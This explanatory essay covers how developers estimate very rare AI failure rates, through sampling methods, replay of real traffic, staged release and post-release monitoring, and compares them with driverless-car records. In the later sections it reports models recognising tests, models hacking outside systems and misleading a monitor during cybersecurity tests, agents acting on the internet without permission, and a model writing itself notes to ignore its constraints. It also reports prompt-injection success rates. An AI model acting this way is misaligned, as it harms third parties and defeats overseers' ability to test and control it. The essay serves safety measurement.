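Tuning a steered sampler requires some harmful answers to learn from, which are hard to collect when failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model toward something that merely makes the failure more likely. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and then delete data, they could train the copy to issue delete commands. Many of its attempts would lack the permissions and count as harmless, but this only wastes samples. It would be worse if the training overlooked one way of deleting data, because the copy might then almost never use it. Penalizing differences from the original model reduces this risk but can't rule it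 out.

Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion. Some events were the appearance of particular tokens in the output. For those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

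That would be accurate enough for many decisions about a failure budget. But these events are far simpler than a catastrophic failure, and the researchers knew the right answers. A developer who didn't know them would have only the samples, which wouldn't include any kind of failure that the copy never produces.

### When failures cluster in a few inputs

In their arithmetic tests, Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in each problem. A single detail often accounted for most of a model's mistakes on a problem. One problem asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

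The researchers used this clustering to build a sampler with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw variants at random and find those the model gets wrong.
2. Make the names and numbers in the failed variants more likely.
3. Draw again from the new distribution, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution and use it for importance sampling.

The last step limits the damage from under-coverage. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no variant can have a weight above 10.

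The best result was a 156-fold reduction in the number of inferences (runs of the model) needed for an equally precise estimate. That was exceptional. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the largest number of votes per answer, the median reduction was 4.6-fold, the second largest was 17-fold, and one combination showed no gain at all. (These figures use the version with a tenth of the original distribution mixed in.)

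The results also depended heavily on voting, because a failure counted only when most of the repeated answers were wrong. On the problem with the 156-fold gain, the reduction was only 1.06-fold with four votes and 2.75-fold with eight. Majority voting filters out random slips and leaves the mistakes that a particular input causes every time, which are the ones that cluster. A service that gives each user a single answer wouldn't get the same benefit.

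Despite its title, the paper gives precise estimates for failure rates of around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, not the 10⁻⁵ of five-nines reliability. The cross-entropy method can't start until it finds a failure. When a million samples contained no failures, the researchers could report only that the rate was below about 5 in a million, just as in ordinary failure-free testing. For somewhat more common failures, the method has the advantage of not needing access to the model's weights.

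### Estimating from the model's internals

Some failures may be too hard to find by any search. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the general problem of *low-probability estimation*, which is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when that property is too rare for random sampling. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory.

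The researchers chose a task small enough that they could check estimates against the true probabilities. The models had one, two or four layers and always gave their most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code ending in a colon. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs.

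Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token, then applied importance sampling. One treated each position separately, calculating how much each input token raised the target token's score and sampling the helpful ones more often. The other took a random walk from one input to the next, so it could also find tokens that mattered only in combination.

The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output. It doesn't need to find an input that produces that output. The more successful version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. In the ideal case, an event with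 a probability of 10⁻⁹ would need only about 32,000 real samples.

The table converts the researchers' average errors into factors, so 10 means that a typical estimate was ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation from recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
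| Input search, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Input search, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Input search was the most accurate approach at every model size. Its random-walk version did best on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. None of the methods was very accurate, and the reported figures overstate their accuracy because the researchers first calibrated each method using the true probabilities. The recombination method stayed worse than input search, and more samples improved it only up to a point, because they can't correct for the fact that the two parts of an activation aren't really independent.

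Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, so searching for inputs would give an estimate of zero. But anyone can estimate the probability of getting that number by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains convincing evidence that it is no longer being tested could be equally hard to catch by search. If an estimate doesn't depend on finding the trigger, developers could also train the model directly to lower it.

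The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer, without sampling. Their method can outperform sampling even on some low-probability events. But the networks have random weights and mathematically simple inputs, which makes them very different from a trained language model.

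### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. A researcher starts with 1,000 samples and keeps the 100 that come closest to the event. They make ten copies of each, change the copies slightly, and again keep the closest 100. Nine rounds use about 9,000 samples, compared with billions for plain sampling, though this doesn't count the work of varying the copies.

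In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations, using Wu and Hilton's models and tokens. They measure closeness by how far the target token's score is below the highest score. They vary the copies by making small random changes that favor activations typical of ordinary inputs.

Input search often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimates for them were zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting came closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

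Some of the activations it explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu also had to assume a distribution for ordinary activations, and they traced some severe underestimates to that assumption. The true probabilities are also known only approximately. If a token has a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce it only about four times, so the standard error is about 48%.

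Splitting also works on partly written answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a model at intervals, copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure and drop some of the others. They then adjust how much each remaining answer counts, so that the estimate stays right on average even if they copy and drop the wrong ones. Early on, they group the answers by the model's activations, because the opening of a toxic story may look innocent. Later they group them by the grader's score.

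They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a story opening that led to a toxic ending about 1.2 times in 100,000. For the best versions, the average of 40 estimates was within 4% of the true rate. But each estimate used about 14,000 samples, and individual estimates were typically off by more than the true rate. The most efficient version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping by the grader's score alone was worse than plain sampling.

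The same study gives an example of under-coverage. After sampling, the researchers loosened the definition of a toxic story, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off under the original definition but 58% too low under the looser one, because its sampler had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best splitting estimates stayed within about 2% of the true rate. A developer whose definition of a catastrophic failure might change has good reason to prefer splitting, or to plan to draw new samples.

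*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through complete answers that favors those with more extreme scores. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of any event rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

### When an underestimate costs more

Which method looks best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton scored their methods mainly with the Itakura–Saito loss. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, then

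loss = R − ln R − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. When the estimates are off by a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is why Wu and Hilton needed their calibration. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how heavily to penalize underestimates.

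When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method won because it tends to overestimate, not because it had become more accurate.

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it. The loosest budget in the running example, 9 × 10⁻⁹ per high-stakes query, allows one dangerous output a year and assumes that other barriers stop 99 in 100. If the true rate is 100 times the estimate, a model that seems to be exactly on budget will produce 100 dangerous outputs a year and cause about one catastrophic accident a year instead of one a century. An overestimate of the same size also does harm, because it would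 delay a safe model or lead the developer to buy unnecessary safeguards. With a method that always overestimates by a factor of 100, the developer could approve only models whose true failure rate is at most a hundredth of the budget.

### How far the methods reach

The table shows the lowest failure rates at which researchers have been able to check each method.

| Study | Lowest rate checked | Models | Type of failure | Access needed |
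|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 14 billion parameters | Harmful answer to a fixed request | Weights |
| Yang and colleagues | About 10⁻⁹ | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Particular tokens and other checkable events in the output | Weights |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10⁻⁵ (10⁻³ for the larger models) | 33 million, 7 billion and 8 billion parameters | Toxic story or harmful answer | Activations |
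| Kim and colleagues | About 10⁻⁴ | Two small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Wrong majority vote on arithmetic | Queries only |
| Wu and Hilton | About 10⁻⁹ | 1 to 4 layers | One particular next token | Weights or activations |
| Parulekar and Liu | About 10⁻⁹ | 1 to 4 layers | One particular next token | Activations |

Researchers have estimated rates near 10⁻⁹, below the loosest budget in the running example, but only for simple events in small models. For harmful answers from models trained to refuse, the lowest rate they have checked is about 10⁻⁴. That is 11,000 times the loosest budget and about 11 billion times the strictest, 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query. None of the studies measured how often an agent does something irreversible.

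The savings would still be valuable if they carried over to catastrophic failures. A 20-fold reduction would cut the cost of failure-free testing from $3.3 million to $165,000 for the loosest budget, and from $330 million to $16.5 million for the budget of 9 × 10⁻¹¹. For the strictest budget, testing would cost about $4 billion even after an 800-fold reduction.

A more basic difficulty is that a budget limits the average failure rate over all queries of the relevant kind, while most of these methods study one query at a time. Even a perfect measurement of every test query would miss a rare trick that none of them uses, just as a tail forecast would. Importance sampling over queries could find such tricks more efficiently. But Kim and colleagues and Wu and Hilton could do this only because they had defined their inputs themselves and knew exactly how likely each one was, which nobody knows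 for the queries a billion people will type.

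## Check whether test results carry over to real use

A failure rate measured in a test applies to that test's mix of queries. To claim the same rate in real use, a developer has to argue that users send a similar mix. The difference between the two mixes sets an exact limit on how far their failure rates can differ.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Suppose 50% of test queries and 60% of real queries are about programming, and the mixes are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.1, and someone would have to replace 10% of the test queries to make the mixes match. If P(x) is the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) is its probability in use, then

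distance = ½ × sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs

The inputs on which a model fails are one such set, so they can be more common in use than in testing by at most this distance:

failure rate in use ≤ tested failure rate + distance

The bound also holds if the model fails on some inputs only part of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. It notes that the bound gives a number only if someone can justify a limit on the distance, and that a small sample of real inputs isn't enough to justify one.

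### One unfamiliar query in a million

Suppose one real query in a million is of a kind missing from the tests. The distance is then at least 10⁻⁶, and so is the bound, however many tests the model has passed. The service with 3 billion queries a day would receive 3,000 of these queries daily. The tests don't show whether the model would handle them all safely or fail on every one.

To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ this way, the developer would have to know the distribution of inputs in real use (the operational profile) to one part in a billion. That would allow three unfamiliar queries a day. A "kind" of query may also be very narrow, since small changes in wording can change a failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

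The bound is calculated as if the model fails on every unfamiliar query. If it fails on only one in 1,000 of them, they add 10⁻⁹ to the failure rate. But the developer needs evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure and can't test kinds of query that nobody has thought of. The best substitute is probably the record of how often earlier models failed on uses that were new at the time.

*A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) describes both additive bounds like this one and multiplicative bounds. A multiplicative bound works better for very low failure rates. If no kind of query is more than twice as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most twice the tested rate. The developer needs only a rough idea of how common each kind of query is, but the tests have to include every kind.

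### When use changes

The obvious way to keep test queries close to real use is to take them from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior.

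Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

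The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. If the replay system had matched the product perfectly, changes in the conversations themselves would have caused an error of about 2.5-fold at most.

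That is reassuring about ordinary chat over a few months. OpenAI expects older conversations to be less representative because people's use of AI has changed so much in the past few years. When Williams and colleagues replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. But these misbehaviors occur at least about once in 100,000 answers, so a new kind of query that makes up a millionth of traffic would hardly affect the results.

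Past conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. Testing agents adds a risk, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, the researchers had another model simulate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model asked to pick the real session from each real and simulated pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

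Replay reveals little about the rarest failures, because a sample of ordinary traffic will usually miss them. If one query in 10,000 is high-stakes, as in the running example, a million replayed queries include about 100 high-stakes ones. Even if the model passes all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such queries is about 3%. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that replays risky conversations more often, which would help with any kind of conversation that appears in the records.

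The developer can also restrict use to conditions that the tests covered, for example by giving a new tool to a small group first. Suppose 0.1% of the 110 million high-stakes queries a year, or 110,000, fall outside those conditions. If a filter blocks 99% of them, 1,100 still reach the model, and a failure on one would use up the loosest budget for the year. The filter also has to recognize unfamiliar queries, which may be as hard as handling them safely.

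### When people search for failures

Attackers deliberately change the mix of queries. Suppose one query in 10 billion contains a trick that always makes the model fail. If the trick spreads online and 10,000 people use it each day, the service's failure rate rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, although the model hasn't changed. The risk from attackers depends on the elicitation probability of the worst input they can find, and the average is little help in estimating it.

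When one query is repeated, the chance that every attempt fails follows the compounding formula. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, ten attempts all fail only 0.1% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that when this chance is averaged over many queries, it usually shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. This is because the easy queries succeed early, and those that remain are less likely to succeed on each attempt. For example, if the queries' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that has never succeeded after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. The pattern depends on how many queries have a very low chance of success, and Llama 3 8B did not follow it in tests of repeated jailbreak attempts.

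When a model resists most attacks, an attacker's chance of success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. The tests used 37 scenarios in which the attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, including destroyed data and unintended payments. The security company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models.

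| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Most of the other companies' models in the comparison had success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's first figure is based on only five successes in 7,124 runs.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Gray Swan also tested an adaptive attacker. It trained the attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, only 2.7% succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks more than three times as safe per attempt, but only slightly safer against an attacker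 who can make 200 attempts at each scenario.

Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack, and each attempt increases their risk of detection. A developer can raise that risk by suspending accounts after a few suspicious queries. The success rate within ten attempts may then matter more than the rate within 200, unless attackers open new accounts or practice on a similar model.

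The main remedy is to search for failures before attackers find them. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but an unsuccessful search shows only what those testers could achieve with that many attempts. It can't give an upper bound on what someone else might find later.

### When a model recognizes a test

Models can often tell test queries from real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Asking models directly may overstate how often they notice a test on their own.

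Conventional tests are even easier to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions, and it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests.

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 opportunities in real use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its tested failure rate will be once in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

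The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that adding a note saying the prompt was a test greatly reduced how much models' own values biased their answers, for almost all the models tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in two models and found no increase in self-preservation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behavior hardly changes when they say they are being tested. The effect probably depends on the model and the behavior, so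 a developer would have to measure it for the failure in question.

Reading a model's outputs isn't enough to detect whether it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using the activations of six open models. But on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

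Replaying real traffic to a model removes most of the clues that it is being tested. However, ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, and a developer who writes such a chance into a test may bring the clues back. A useful check is to tell the model in some runs that the situation is real and in others that it is a test. If the failure rates differ, the developer shouldn't rely on either one alone.

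### When a model mistakes reality for a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

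In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model's written reasoning during the run had treated only about 1% that way. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

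When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possibility much more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to that reasoning and about 50% without it.

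Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from 69% to 23%.

Believing they were being tested seems to have made some models more reckless here, so a test could overstate the failure rate in real use. The more common worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which would make a test understate it. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The program running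 the test also tried to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the problem because none of them included a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed signs of both simulation and reality. Its pre-release tests now include such tasks, but it expects other gaps remain and calls representative alignment tests an open research problem. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. That supports restricting use to tested conditions, but because the isolation failed in these incidents, a developer also needs evidence that the restriction is working.

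### What a stated failure rate means

Failure rates varied widely across test conditions and real use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found seven runs with break-ins this serious, or one in 69 million. Of the roughly 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, six were part of the first three incidents, or one in 23,500. In the simulated exercise, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82%. These figures cover different models and somewhat different behavior, but most of the gap probably comes from the conditions.

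A failure rate needs to be reported with the conditions under which it was measured, including the model version, its tools and safeguards, the source and dates of the queries, how many attempts an attacker had, and who or what graded the results. Stating these conditions narrows the claim and shows what would have to stay the same for it to remain true.

Even the loosest budget in the running example requires three years' worth of high-stakes queries without a failure. If the developer took them all from real traffic, the oldest would predate many of the tools now in use. If the developer used only the latest month, they would have about 9 million queries and an upper confidence bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, 36 times the budget.

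A very low failure rate is easier to defend for a narrow system. If an agent can only approve or reject refunds on a fixed form, ordinary code can enforce the tested conditions, and the developer can list nearly every kind of input the agent will get. For a general chatbot, a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ depends mostly on how a billion people will use it, which no test of the model can establish.

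## Measure failures after release

The developer of a deployed model doesn't have to guess its operational profile, because users supply the queries. The service with 3 billion queries a day answers 3 × 10⁸ of them in under two and a half hours. If none of those queries causes a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 10⁻⁸ per query. A full day without failures lowers the bound to 10⁻⁹. Deployment is therefore the largest test available, but failures during it affect real people.

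### Widening use in stages

A developer can limit the damage by giving a new model to a small random share of users and widening its use by a fixed factor after each stage without a failure. The table uses a factor of ten and one-day stages. Each bound is 3 divided by the number of queries in that stage.

| Day | Share of traffic | Queries | 95% upper bound if no query fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
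| 2 | 0.01% | 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 1% | 30 million | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 10% | 300 million | 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 100% | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁷. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 300 failures on the first day. In a staged release, the model has a 72% chance of getting through the first three days without a failure, but only a 4% chance of getting through the first four. The developer would almost certainly stop at or before 1% of traffic, after about three failures.

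Expanding use by a smaller factor at each stage is safer but slower. If the failure rate is exactly at the bound, the next stage will produce 30 failures on average if use grows tenfold, and six if it doubles. With doubling, reaching full use takes 18 days. Each doubling stage is still about as large as all earlier use combined, so by Littlewood and Strigini's even-chance result, an observer with no other evidence should expect half of these stages to contain a failure. With tenfold stages, the observer should expect a failure in 90% of them.

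These bounds are valid only if early users resemble later ones, so the sample has to be random. People who volunteer for a beta release may use a model differently from everyone else, and attackers may ignore a product until it is popular. A fault triggered by a particular date would pass every stage and then affect all users at once.

The bounds are also much looser for high-stakes queries. Day six includes only about 300,000 of them, so if none fails, the bound is 10⁻⁵, which is 1,100 times the loosest budget in the running example.

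### Failures that nobody detects

An absence of reports is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure. Undetected failures loosen the upper bound on the failure rate, just as a grader's misses do in testing. If monitors and users catch one failure in ten, a day at full use without a report supports a bound of 10⁻⁸ rather than 10⁻⁹. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% would tighten the bound as much as a fivefold increase in traffic.

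As with a grader, the developer can measure the detection rate by planting known dangerous outputs, though this takes more than a few examples. If the monitors flag 5 of 50, the best estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4%. At 4%, the bound would be 25 times looser than if the monitors caught every dangerous output.

For more common failures, developers can estimate the total by comparing two independent sources of reports, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 200 failures and users report 50, with 20 on both lists. The monitor found 40% of the failures that users reported, so it probably found about 40% of all failures, which puts the total at about 500. If both sources tend to catch the same obvious failures, the true total is higher.

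Some failures become known only months later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 driverless-car incidents in a public database that relies on press reports, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. If delays followed an exponential curve with that average, only 4% of failures would be on record a week after they happened. A developer's own logs are available much sooner, but they may not show what a user later did with a dangerous answer.

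AI companies appear to have missed serious failures of their own models. According to the news site CTech, there are indications that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic detected this year's cybersecurity test incidents as they unfolded. Outsiders also depend on what a company chooses to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. OpenAI calls this "the wiki incident", but it could be counted as one failure or as roughly 17,000, depending on whether the statistics count incidents or posts.

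### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best worked case, because their operators have to report crashes and the largest US operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles would be enough. Their benchmark was the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles without a death needed to show at 95% confidence that a car does no worse is

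ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need at least 12.5 years, and longer than that because some will have fatal crashes. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than people do, an 80% chance of demonstrating it would require 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show the same reduction in them. Kalra and Paddock, who wrote the study for the research organization RAND, concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

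By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly by carrying passengers. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
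|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death | not reported separately | about 3 (US average) | unknown |

The evidence on injuries is strong, even for serious injuries, where the figure is based on only three crashes. A count of three is compatible with a true average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

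The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the record includes at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the US average. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

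Independent researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because the law requires them to report crashes but not miles.

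A good record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's total mileage combines many software versions, and about 100 million of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped.

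High mileage also gives little protection against a shared fault, because the miles test cars one at a time and a shared fault can affect a whole fleet at once. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. In April, its cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

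### Published figures for language models

Language models have no public equivalent of Waymo's record. OpenAI's study of replayed conversations gives true failure rates after release, but most of the failures it counts are mild.

The best-known percentages concern users' mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures measure the share of users who showed such signs. A failure rate would also require the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT made matters worse. The figures are also sensitive to grading errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 for psychosis or mania would produce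 more false cases than the total OpenAI reported.

OpenAI also has models search real conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened. Misbehavior was about twice as common in those conversations. That ratio can help reviewers decide what to read first, but converting it into a failure rate requires knowing how common misbehavior is overall.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track and disclose misaligned behavior in its models, and included six reports from the previous six months. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) says all six cases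 came from training or evaluation, and quotes an analyst who calls the process internal and voluntary. The reports are useful descriptions of how models can fail, but six reports in six months don't give a failure rate, and none measures failures after release.

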